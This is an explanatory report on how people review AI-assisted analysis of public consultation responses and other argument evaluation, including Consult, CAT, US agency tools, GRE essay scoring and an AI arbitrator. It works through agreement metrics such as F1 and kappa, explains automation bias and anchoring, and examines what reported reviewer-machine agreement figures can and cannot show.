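# Human Review of AI-Assisted Argument Evaluation: Where Human Judgement Adds Value and Where It Is Overridden

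## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop when a machine evaluates arguments?

A human in the loop is a person who must review, correct or approve a machine's output before anyone uses it. Argument evaluation means deciding what a text argues, which side it takes, how good its reasons are, or whether it deserves a reply. Governments do this in bulk whenever they invite the public to comment on a plan. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and analysing them takes civil servants hundreds of thousands of hours, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by the Incubator for AI, the government's in-house AI team. Examination bodies, arbitration services and academic journals do related work. Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can now do the first reading. Institutions that use them usually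 promise that a person stays in charge of the result, but this can mean several different things.

Take an invented case. A town council proposes to close a shopping street to cars and receives this:

> I run the pharmacy on Station Road. If you close it to cars, my older customers cannot collect their prescriptions. You counted traffic in August, when schools are shut, so your survey proves nothing. Keep the road open.

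A machine can produce at least four things from these words. It can identify themes in two steps. Theme generation lists the points made across all the responses, and theme mapping marks which of those points each response contains. It can also label the stance, here opposition, and score the argument's quality, say two out of three. Finally, it can flag the August traffic count as a point the council ought to answer. Erickson (2026), in slides on AI and public comments, lists further jobs, including grouping duplicates, identifying the type of commenter and detecting AI-written comments.

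The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to the news report *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

The four outputs fail in different ways. *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*, a study of comments on US rules, separates a "forest-for-the-trees" problem, extracting the overall themes, from a "needle-in-the-haystack" problem, finding the most substantive comments. Mistakes matter less for theme counts. If 400 people complain about the council's evidence and the machine misses the pharmacist, the chart barely changes. But if the pharmacist is the only person who noticed the August count, missing that one comment means losing the point altogether.

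### Scoring a machine against a reviewer

Suppose the council's list has four themes. A reviewer and a machine each mark the pharmacist's response:

| Theme | Reviewer | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| A. Access for older and disabled people | yes | yes |
| B. Trade for local shops | no | no |
| C. Quality of the council's evidence | yes | no |
| D. Air quality | no | no |

Precision is the share of the machine's marks that the reviewer also made. The machine made one mark and the reviewer agrees with it, so precision is 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's marks that the machine found, here one of two, or 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

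F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 2/3

The F1 score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). A machine that ticked all four themes would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 would also be 2/3. A machine that misses a real objection can therefore get the same score as one that adds two false ones.

The Incubator for AI explains its scoring with the same pattern of marks. It computes F1 for each response and then averages, so a long response with many themes counts no more than a short one. If neither side marks any theme, F1 is undefined and the response is excluded. The calculation treats the reviewer's marks as the correct answer, though the Incubator concedes that nothing establishes them as correct. F1 stays at 2/3 if the two columns are swapped, because it measures overlap with one particular reader. That overlap is a measure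 of accuracy only if the reader is right.

F1 also ignores the boxes that both left empty and makes no allowance for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa accounts for both. It starts from raw inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people, or a person and a machine, give the same item the same label. Here the reviewer and the machine agree on three boxes out of four, or 0.75. Kappa then adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. The reviewer ticked half the boxes and the machine a quarter. If each ticked boxes at random at those rates, both would tick a given box with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and both would leave it blank with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so chance agreement is 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.5.

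kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Four boxes are far too few to give a reliable kappa. Real evaluations pool hundreds or thousands of labels.

### Which outputs have a right answer

A comment's stance usually has a right answer. If a pharmacist's comment ends by opposing a closure and a machine marks it as support, anyone can confirm the mistake by reading the last sentence. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, ran four language models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on what shops must stock in order to accept federal food benefits. The models got the stance right 91 to 96% of the time when checked against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand.

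The models did much worse on themes. The researchers asked them to pick each comment's main argument from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, and their choices matched the hand labels only 41 to 70% of the time. When the models had to name the argument in their own words, all four named the same theme for 1.4% of comments. Some of these misses are plain errors, but many probably aren't, because the hand labels are themselves one reading of the comments. One careful reader would say the pharmacist's main argument is about the prescriptions, and another would choose the August survey.

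Even stance is harder to judge when the question is narrower. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, matched comments sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency to the specific legal duties the comments discuss, then coded a sample of 100 themselves without seeing the machine's answers. Kappa between machine and human was 0.82 on whether a comment addresses a duty and about 0.70 on the stance it takes. Some of the gap may arise because a commenter can welcome a rule but object to one deadline in it.

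The reply flag combines a question of fact with a judgement. Somebody can look up whether the council counted traffic in August, but deciding whether that fact matters enough to need an answer requires a judgement about the survey, the street and the council's duties. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises AI agents that can "surface the unique comments that require a response". Finding unique comments is mostly a matter of comparing texts, but the slogan conflates it with the separate job of deciding which ones require a response.

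Assessing an argument's quality requires the most judgement. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) divided quality into the three types that most later research uses. Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, depends on how well the argument persuades its audience through credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, fitting style and good order. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, depends on whether the argument helps to settle the issue in a way its audience can accept, which includes rebutting foreseeable objections.

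The pharmacist does better on some of these than others. The August point is relevant, but it isn't enough to show that the survey proves nothing. Running a pharmacy gives the writer credibility on prescriptions. The response doesn't answer the likely objection that the council could exempt disabled drivers from the closure.

Two experts often give the same argument different marks. Three annotators working with Wachsmuth scored 304 short debate texts from 1 to 3 on fifteen dimensions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that suits ordered scores. Even the best-matched pair of annotators reached only 0.51 on overall quality and 0.26 on emotional appeal. Agreement was higher on logical dimensions than on rhetorical ones, but still modest at around 0.45. On each dimension, all three annotators gave the same score to fewer than half the texts. Romberg,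 Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets of this kind and concluded that an argument may have several valid assessments and no single correct one. Only 24 of the datasets preserve individual annotators' labels, so users of the rest cannot see who disagreed with whom.

Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) go further in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, arguing that nobody can judge the dialectical quality of an isolated argument because the verdict depends on the audience and the opposing case. In a consultation, the opposing case is the council's proposal and its survey. A machine that receives only the pharmacist's words lacks this case, and so does a reviewer who sees only the response and a score.

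Machines can still approximate human verdicts on quality. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve models compare pairs of arguments on each of the three kinds of quality. The best model reached a kappa of 0.493 with human judgements. All twelve were openly downloadable models of modest size, so the strongest current systems might do better. It is also unclear how much agreement to expect, because only one crowd worker judged each pair and nobody measured how far two workers would have agreed. The researchers then converted wins and losses into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which an argument of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). An argument of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times in four. Each score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other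 arguments on the same topic.

A correction, meaning any change a reviewer makes to the machine's output, therefore does not always fix an error. Changing "support" to "oppose" does, but raising a quality score from two to three usually replaces one defensible judgement with another. An institution's reason for wanting the second kind of change has to be that it trusts, or has authorised, the reviewer's judgement.

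### Where the person sits

People can enter the process at six points, and institutions describe nearly all of them as human review.

The earliest human step is writing the criteria. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, presents research by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who used an automated script to feed 63 United Nations documents to a language model. The raw output had 57 overlapping themes, which two further passes under the researchers' rules reduced to nine. "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist," Leam writes. If the council's rules fold complaints about evidence into a general theme called "opposition to the scheme", the pharmacist's best point will be missing from every chart, however well the machine maps the arguments.

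Next, a policy team approves the categories. It adds, edits or removes themes on the machine's list before the mapping starts, as British officials do with a government tool called Consult. The team has real power over the result, but it starts from a list it did not write.

A reviewer can also check each item. In non-blind review, the reviewer sees the machine's marks first and edits them. In blind review, the reviewer judges the text without seeing the machine's output, as Fan and Yao did in their audit, and the two sets of judgements are then compared. Non-blind review takes less work because the reviewer only has to change what looks wrong. Blind review requires a full reading, but it yields a judgement that the machine's output has not influenced.

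Checking a sample takes even less work. An institution can use the results to judge whether a tool is good enough to use on the full set of responses, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions did. But the check corrects only errors within the sample, so if the pharmacist's response is not in it, theme C stays unticked.

A person can also settle disagreements between runs of a model. Fan and Yao describe a design by Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg in which GPT-4 labels every text twice and a human decides the cases where the two runs differ, with 88 to 95% accuracy on yes-or-no tasks. The human reviews the texts that GPT-4 labels inconsistently, but not those where it makes the same mistake in both runs.

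The final decision comes last. The councillor who votes on Station Road may have read a two-page summary and none of the responses. A human then controls the outcome, but there may be no human control over how the arguments are read. Only the person who checks each item meets the strict definition at the start of this section, because only that person reviews each evaluation before it is used. The Incubator for AI's looser definition, the incorporation of human review and decision-making into an AI process, would cover all six.

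### How the machine's answer prevails

A reviewer's judgement is overridden when the machine's output stands even though the reviewer, judging independently, would have decided otherwise. Logs cannot record this directly because they don't show what the reviewer would have decided independently. To estimate how often it happens, researchers need blind judgements of the same texts for comparison. A reviewer's judgement can be overridden in three ways.

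One is deference, where the reviewer leaves the output unchanged because the machine gave it, without checking it. Suppose the machine has ticked theme A for the pharmacist's response and left theme C empty. The reviewer would have ticked both on a blank form, but saves this one as it is.

The workflow can also keep the item from the reviewer. Parker, Miracle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process*, tested language models that sort the text of letters about US environmental reviews into comments, which subject experts should examine, and non-comments. They warned that if the machine fails to recognise relevant text, nobody may discover or address the comment in it. One of their models mostly erred towards forwarding too much, since it recognised only 17% of the non-comments, but it also missed 9% of genuine comments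 (a recall of 0.91). In a workflow that forwards only what the machine has flagged, those missed comments would never reach an expert, however careful or independent that expert was.

The third way is a lack of authority. The reviewer reads the response and sees that the August count needs an answer, but cannot add it to the list of points for reply because the list has closed, a manager must approve changes, or the software does not offer the option. Reviewers often have only partial authority. In the evaluation of Consult, they could mark a response "None of the above" if it raised a topic missing from the list, which recorded the gap but did not by itself create the missing theme.

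Training reviewers to be more sceptical might reduce deference, but it doesn't help when a passage is hidden from them or the form is locked. An unchanged output is poor evidence of which problem an institution has, because it looks the same whether the reviewer agreed, deferred or had no power to object.

### Trusting too much, and too little

Deference has several causes, some of them reasonable. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, over available contrary evidence. If the machine doesn't flag the pharmacist's response, a reviewer with automation bias doesn't check the survey's dates, even though the survey is one click away.

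Anchoring is the influence of a first suggested answer on a later judgement. A colleague's mark in the margin can cause it, as can a machine's suggestion, and it can affect a reviewer who reads every word. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to label themes in conversations about health and vaccination. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when measured against the labels of workers who had no help, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. The model's answers were the same in both comparisons. Automation bias implies that the reviewer went against evidence, so it is easiest to establish for stance, dates and other matters with a right answer. Anchoring can move a judgement from one defensible reading to another without producing a mistake that anyone could identify.

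A reviewer can be right to change their mind under a machine's influence. In the study by Najera and colleagues, a human annotator first labelled 40 comments blind and then saw the models' labels and the quotations behind them. The annotator had labelled one comment as concerning the health of less-affluent people. A quotation picked out by a model persuaded the annotator that this was too narrow, and they changed the label to the health of the population as a whole. A good colleague's remark can prompt the same kind of correction, but in a table of changed labels it looks the same as anchoring.

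Justified reliance means accepting a tool's output because the tool has a known record of accuracy at the task in hand. If a tool gets stance right 95 times in 100 and a tired reviewer manages 90, it is sensible to leave the tool's stance labels alone, because when the two disagree, the tool's answer will usually be the better one. But a good record on one task does not justify reliance on another. With open-ended prompts, Mistral-Medium had the highest average stance accuracy in the same study, at 95.6%. Given the experts' categories, it had the lowest theme accuracy of the four models, at 41%. A reviewer who accepted its theme labels because of its stance record would be wrong more often than right. If the council has told residents that a person checks every response, reliance also breaks that promise, even when it improves the labels.

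The opposite error is unwarranted distrust. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, often after seeing it make one mistake. A reviewer who sees the tool label a sarcastic response as support, and then redoes every stance label by hand, may well add more errors than the tool made. Both errors hinder complementarity, in which person and machine together do better than either alone. To achieve it, the reviewer has to know which of the machine's outputs to keep and which to reconsider. On the pharmacist's response, that means keeping the stance and ticking theme C.

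## How do working systems divide the task between machine and reviewer?

Two British government tools, Consult and the Department for Transport's Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), generate themes and map them to responses, but their reviewers do different work. In Consult's evaluations, people checked the mapping of thousands of individual responses. The Department for Transport made that check optional and directs its reviewers mainly to the list of themes. US agencies use AI to sort comments on proposed rules, but they publish much less about what their reviewers do.

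### Consult: a list to approve and boxes to tick

The Consult system first rewrites the consultation question, adding background so that it makes sense on its own. *Consult*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes the later steps. A language model, GPT-4o at the time, labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then batches the responses by label and lists the topics in each batch. Later passes merge duplicates and reword the topics neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

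The team rejected BERTopic, an older method of grouping texts by topic, partly because officials could not easily apply their own list of themes. The code for the newer pipeline is public, and the PyPI page for the software library, *ThemeFinder*, describes an optional step that cuts the list to a target number of themes. The page also advises against using the package for critical work while it is still in incubation.

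Because the themes are worded neutrally, the count for one theme can combine opponents and supporters. On Station Road, the pharmacist worries that older customers won't reach the shop, while another resident may hope that older people could cross the street safely. Both responses might fall under theme A, access for older and disabled people, and an official would need the stance labels to separate them.

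People first intervene at sign-off, when the policy team edits the machine's long list of themes for each question. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that policy professionals saw example responses for each theme in Consult's first live trial, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Examples help a team spot themes that are badly worded or poorly supported by the responses. They help less with themes the machine missed, since those have no examples to show. The Digital Government Hub's summary of the Scottish evaluation lists both the sign-off process and the detection of missing themes as areas for improvement.

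Once the team has approved the list of themes, the model assigns each response any number of them, including none, and gives a reason. In the evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the reviewer's screen showed one response to one question and the themes Consult had chosen. The reviewer could tick or untick any theme before saving. Besides "None of the above", reviewers could choose "No reason given", an option Consult lacked, for a response that did not really answer the question. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two rounds of review, so the list could still change after the team had approved it.

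For this check, two reviewers examined each of 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions, and single reviewers then examined up to 5,000 responses per question. DWP had to start before the consultation closed, so a single reviewer later checked 200 responses per question to see whether the themes still fit the full set. The Incubator for AI does not describe any item-by-item check of the responses outside these samples.

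For those responses, officials have a dashboard that shows how often each theme appears and lets them open the original text. In a May 2025 press release, DSIT promised that officials would always use the dashboard to review the themes and the sorting of responses into them. Users can also edit any output they disagree with, according to the transparency record, but they have to find it first. If Consult left theme C unticked for the pharmacist, an official who filters the responses by theme C will not see the pharmacist's. A search for "August" would find it, but only someone who already suspected a problem with the traffic count would think to search for that word. A wrong tick is easier to catch because it puts the response in a list where it looks out of place.

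An institution can also decide which texts the machine processes. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses and used Consult to help identify themes in the written answers to its questionnaire. Many water companies, regulators and campaign groups had sent long documents that did not follow the questionnaire, and policy experts analysed these individually. This ensured that a person read the most technical submissions, but it also guaranteed an expert's attention to organisations able to write such documents and not to members of the public who filled in the form.

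Consult is still in limited use. The government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The pilot has supported 38 live consultations across ten departments, according to *Innovation and prototyping*, a page of the government's digital roadmap. The July sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), offers other civil servants a waitlist because demand exceeds capacity. By September the team could take on no new consultations and was testing the tool on a small number of live ones, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

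### CAT: reviewers work mainly on the themes

The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. In April, Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department had rolled out the tool. The department's evaluation covers version 1.0, which it piloted on four live exercises with 198,000 responses in total.

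CAT makes several passes over the same responses, using models from Google's Gemini family. Each pass, which the department calls an "analyst", processes the responses in batches and in a different random order, so that a response's position has less influence on the result. The passes produce many duplicate themes, which further model calls merge into one list with a title and description for each theme. A team can also ask for separate lists for different groups, such as organisations and members of the public.

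Alongside the main themes, CAT extracts what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter a great deal for policy. The pharmacist's remark about August would be one. Reviewers can trace each final theme back to the passes that produced it and read the model's explanation for creating or merging it. Because the model generates this explanation, it helps a reviewer find a doubtful merger but does not show that the merger was right.

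Reviewers then read a random sample of responses alongside the list. They can remove, reword, merge or split themes, add new ones or confirm the existing ones, and they justify each final theme with a comment. Reading raw responses gives them a chance to notice what the machine left out. They may also remove a theme they consider unimportant for policy, even if respondents raised it. This policy judgement takes effect before anyone has counted how many people made the point.

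In a survey of 15 users, 60% called this review easy and the rest called it somewhat easy. Reviewers still struggled with some decisions, such as whether to use one general theme on accessible travel or a separate theme for each mode of transport, and they regularly wanted to discuss changes with a colleague. The lists could also be long. In a consultation on booking driving tests, the final list averaged 16 main themes and 64 golden insights per question.

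To help reviewers decide how many responses to read, the Department for Transport built a calculator. It simulated 200,000 imaginary consultations and recorded how often a sample of a given size contained the themes. In the department's example, 5,000 responses contain 15 themes, and each theme appears in at least 5% of responses. The calculator suggests reading 120 responses to be 95% confident that every theme turns up at least once. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The chance that a theme found in 5% of responses is absent from 120 chosen at random is

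0.95^120 ≈ 0.002

Even if all 15 themes were that rare, the chance of missing at least one would be at most about 15 × 0.002, or 3%.

So the sample is large enough to find common themes, provided that the reviewer recognises each one when it appears. But it is very unlikely to include a point that only one person made. If only the pharmacist noticed the August count, the chance that this response is in the sample is 120/5,000, or 2.4%. The golden insights are meant to fill this gap, but the machine searches for them. A reviewer can reword or drop a listed insight but will rarely discover one the machine missed. The department tells reviewers to read more responses if they keep finding new themes, and in consultations with fewer than 50 responses they had to read everything.

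After the review, several models judge whether each approved theme appears in each response, and CAT marks the theme only if a majority of them agree. Suppose there are three models and each makes the wrong call 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

This roughly halves the error rate. But if all three models misread sarcasm in the same way, voting won't correct the mistake.

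Reviewers could use split votes to decide what to check, as they do in the double-labelling design that Fan and Yao describe. CAT v1.0 does not route split votes to a person, though the department suggests that disagreement between models could be used to flag responses for an expert in future. The department also tried using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers, but these did not help because they were close to 100% for every mark the team tested, including marks that reviewers considered wrong.

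A person checks the marks only if the team running the consultation wants them checked. In the pilots, social researchers reviewed 720 responses to seven questions and changed any mark they disagreed with. A team asking about net zero ports reviewed all of its responses, which averaged only 34 per question.

The department defends the optional check by pointing to how officials use the results. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the percentage who mention a theme does not measure public opinion. In its guidance, the department therefore prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact figures, so occasional errors in the marks should do little harm. The evaluation's accuracy results, including an F1 of 0.75 against marks by people who had not seen the machine's, support this argument for broad patterns. The argument is weaker when an official uses the marks to find everyone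 who challenged the evidence, because a single missed response may contain an important challenge.

CAT also gives officials a 95% confidence interval for each theme's percentage. It draws 1,000 random resamples from the marked responses, recalculates the percentage each time and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. The interval reflects chance variation in who responded but not errors in the marking. For a theme marked in 20% of 5,000 responses, it would run from about 19% to 21%. If the models had missed a quarter of the true cases and added no false ones, the correct figure would be about 27%. Officials could not detect this error from the interval, but a reviewer could find it by checking a sample of unmarked responses.

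The last human step is writing the report, and officials usually read responses to choose quotations for it. In a consultation on reforming the railways, officials identified themes by hand before they looked at CAT's list, which they used only as a cross-check. CAT therefore could not have influenced their first list.

Other public bodies have divided the work differently. The Department of Health and Social Care used a machine to group responses, then had officials read representative quotations from each group and name it. For the Big Listen, a consultation by England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, reviewers checked each machine-generated theme against the 20 sentences closest to it in meaning. That analysis did not then label individual responses. Both methods show reviewers text that fits a group or theme, so neither is well suited to finding text that fits none.

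### US agencies: clusters, stance labels and draft replies

US agencies sorted comments on proposed rules long before language models existed. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Software now does some of this work. Agencies list their AI systems in public inventories, but the entries are short, and those on comment analysis give little detail about what a reviewer sees or may change.

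The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) inventory has two entries from one of its agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and they differ on human review. *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review* describes a tool, listed as still in development, that groups similar comments into clusters. Staff manually review all responses after using it. The clusters influence which comments a reviewer reads together, but a reviewer still reads a comment that was put in the wrong cluster.

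The other is the tool that labels each commenter's stance, which HHS listed in its 2024 inventory under "Implementation and Assessment". Its entry, HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, describes no human check. The CDC developed the tool while analysing comments on a 2023 amendment to its foreign quarantine rules. It chose generative AI over a classifier trained on hand-labelled comments because such a classifier might not work on the next rule. This spares staff the labelling, but they could have used hand labels to test the tool. The entry lists documentation of the evaluation data as missing or unavailable. CDC staff may well read the same comments for other purposes, but the entry does not require them to check the stance labels.

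*AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports, citing the Department of Transportation's AI plans, that the department uses agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps on its own) to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. It does not mention a human check. A research project by the department's programme office for intelligent transport systems (ITS JPO), *Categorizing Public Comments for CAFE Rulemakings*, has also explored several AI methods for sorting comments on fuel-economy rules.

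At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), AI also drafts replies. The agency said in 2025 that it might use AI to help read and respond to comments on "certain rulemakings", according to *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025). National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes two relevant entries in EPA's 2025 inventory, released in February 2026. In a pilot at Region 8, one of the agency's regional offices, generative AI summarises public comments and drafts responses. A second tool, not yet deployed, would pick out "substantive material" from comments on proposed rules.

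EPA does not class the Region 8 pilot as high-impact, on the grounds that its output is not the "principal basis" for decisions. That classification does not show whether the person who approves a draft reply also reads the comment it answers. An official who reads only the summary and the draft can improve the wording but cannot restore an objection that both omit. The planned tool could hide objections at an earlier stage, a risk that Parker and colleagues raised about software that separates comments from non-comments.

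### Essay scoring: two separate scores

Some examination bodies hide the machine's score from the human rater. Educational Testing Service (ETS) has done this for the essay in the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. A trained rater scores the essay on a scale up to six, and a program called e-rater scores it separately. If the two scores are close, ETS averages them. If they are far apart, a second human rater scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

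Suppose the first human rater gives an essay 3 and the machine gives it 5. The machine's score triggers a second human reading, and the second rater gives the essay 4. The candidate receives 3.5, the average of the two human scores only.

Raters in this system cannot edit the machine's score, and they don't need to, because they score the essay before the two scores are compared. A disagreement therefore shows up even if the rater would have deferred to the machine on seeing its score. On Consult's review screen, the same deference would look like agreement. However, a person still has to read every essay in this system, and the machine saves only the routine second reading. The system also misses mistakes that the rater and the machine share. If both overrate a fluent essay with a weak argument, their scores agree and no second rater sees it.

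### HyEnA: people and algorithms take turns

In Consult and CAT, people correct a list that a machine has written. HyEnA, the method presented in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), has people write the list and uses algorithms to choose what they read and compare. An algorithm first picks a varied selection of opinions so that annotators do not keep reading the same point. The annotators read these opinions and write down the key arguments. An algorithm then selects pairs of arguments that might be duplicates, people judge whether the two mean the same thing, and the software uses their answers to group the arguments into a shorter list.

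The researchers tested HyEnA on three sets of opinions from Dutch citizens about relaxing Covid-19 restrictions. On a common set of opinions, it covered more of the arguments than an automated system did, with higher precision. It also took less human effort than a fully manual analysis by experts, without a loss of quality. The researchers argue for involving people because automated methods handle familiar viewpoints well but new ones poorly. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so HyEnA's advantage over a fully automated system may now be smaller.

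For the pharmacist, the most important part of HyEnA is how it selects opinions for people to read. Its algorithm favours variety, so it should be more likely than a random draw to select an unusual remark about a traffic count in August. But nobody reads the opinions it leaves out. The method also lists arguments without labelling every response, so a council that wanted to know how many people made each point would still need to map responses to arguments.

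### The AI arbitrator: a complete draft for a person to sign

The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who agree to a decision on documents alone. According to the association, the system reads the submissions and summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can check that it has understood them. It then analyses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final decision.

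This arbitrator has far more authority than a reviewer of consultation themes, because they can reject the machine's conclusion as well as its reading of the evidence. But they start from a complete, reasoned draft, whereas a GRE rater has no power over the machine's score but forms a judgement before the two are compared. The parties can also check the machine's summary and object before it drafts the award if their argument is missing. Consultations have no such check, so the pharmacist cannot know whether the council's software picked up the August count.

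The table compares these systems by the reviewer's position and powers. "Not stated" means the published descriptions discussed above do not specify the point.

| System and step | What the machine produces | Where the reviewer starts | What the reviewer may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult: theme sign-off | A long list of themes | The machine's list | Add, edit or remove themes |
| Consult: sample review | Themes for each response | One response and the machine's themes | Any tick; can report that a theme is missing |
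| Consult: dashboard | Theme counts and sorted responses | The counts, with responses available to open | Any output the reviewer finds and disagrees with |
| CAT: theme review | Main themes and golden insights | The machine's list and a random sample of responses | Add, remove, reword, merge or split themes |
| CAT: mapping | Themes for each response, by majority vote | The machine's marks, if the team chooses to review them | Any mark in the responses reviewed |
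| CDC: clustering | Groups of similar comments | Grouped comments, all of which staff read | Not stated |
| CDC: stance tool | A stance label for each comment | Not stated | Not stated |
| Department of Transportation | Categories and sentiment | Not stated | Not stated |
| EPA Region 8 pilot | Summaries and draft replies | Not stated | Not stated |
| GRE essay scoring | A separate score | The essay, without the machine's score | Nothing in the machine's score; a large gap brings in a second rater |
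| HyEnA | A selection of opinions, pairs to compare and groups of arguments | Citizens' own words | People write the arguments and decide which ones match |
| AI arbitrator | A draft award | The draft award | The reasoning and the outcome |

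## What does agreement between reviewer and machine prove?

When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested Consult on its Pathways to Work consultation, reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before making up their own minds, so this figure doesn't measure how often they would have chosen the same themes on their own. It also includes responses for which they would have chosen different themes but left Consult's in place.

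Let *d* be the share of responses on which a reviewer would have decided differently, and *c* the share of those that the reviewer actually changes. If reviewers leave everything else alone,

share unchanged = 1 − *d* × *c*

Very different values of *d* and *c* produce the same 73%:

| Reviewer would have decided differently | Share of those the reviewer changes | Responses unchanged | Responses where the machine overrides the reviewer |
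|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | all | 73% | none |
| 36% | three-quarters | 73% | 9% |
| 54% | half | 73% | 27% |

Recording only edits doesn't distinguish these cases, but it does put an upper limit on agreement. Unless reviewers made changes they didn't believe in, they disagreed with Consult on at least the 27% of responses they changed. An uninfluenced reader's agreement with Consult could be much lower than the remaining 73%.

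### Consult's three evaluations

In the Scottish Government's consultation on cosmetic procedures, six reviewers divided the responses among them, so one person edited the themes Consult had assigned to each response. They left 60% of responses unchanged, and Consult's F1 score against the edited version was 0.76. The reviewers edited actively, adding themes 1,671 times and removing them 763 times. They also used the label "Other", for a point missing from the list of themes, almost 17 times as often as Consult did.

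The Incubator for AI judged the 0.76 score by comparing it with an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and ticked identical themes for 62% of responses. It concluded that Consult differs from a reviewer about as much as two people differ. But the two scores come from different consultations, and the Incubator does not say in its evaluation whether the earlier reviewers had seen Consult's ticks. In September 2026, the Incubator was still giving 0.76 and 60% as the tool's headline results.

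The Independent Water Commission's evaluation compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two groups, and 0.74 between the groups. The press release calls Consult "at least as accurate and reliable as humans".

That conclusion depends on whether the reviewers worked blind, which the release does not say. It mentions that experts needed 22 hours "to check the results", which suggests, but does not establish, that they saw Consult's output. The Independent Water Commission's interim summary said only that the evaluation had compared the tool's output with human reviewers' on a sample of responses, and promised more detail in the final report. The methodology section of the Commission's final summary of responses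 repeats that description almost word for word and adds nothing about the evaluation's design.

The press release also says that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had one. A fairer comparison would use Consult's average match rate with each group, which is at most 69% if both figures count exact matches on the same responses. Consult can have matched both groups only where they matched each other, on 55% of responses, so its two match rates add up to at most 83 + 55 = 138%. An average of 69% would still beat 55%, but by a much smaller margin than 83% does.

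DWP's evaluation was far larger, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 reviewed responses. In the first phase, two reviewers separately edited the themes for each response. They ended up with identical themes for 65% of responses, and their F1 against each other was 0.710. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each response, leaving Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of cases, and Consult's F1 was 0.816. A smaller check after the consultation closed also found 73% unchanged, with an F1 of 0.849. From the two main phases, the Incubator for AI concluded that Consult's mapping was "more similar to reviewers than reviewers' mappings were to each other".

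| Consultation | Did reviewers see Consult's ticks? | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | Yes | F1 0.76, 60% identical | F1 0.81, 62% identical (from an earlier evaluation) |
| Independent Water Commission | Not stated | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 |
| DWP | Yes | F1 0.816, 73% identical | F1 0.710, 65% identical (from an earlier phase) |

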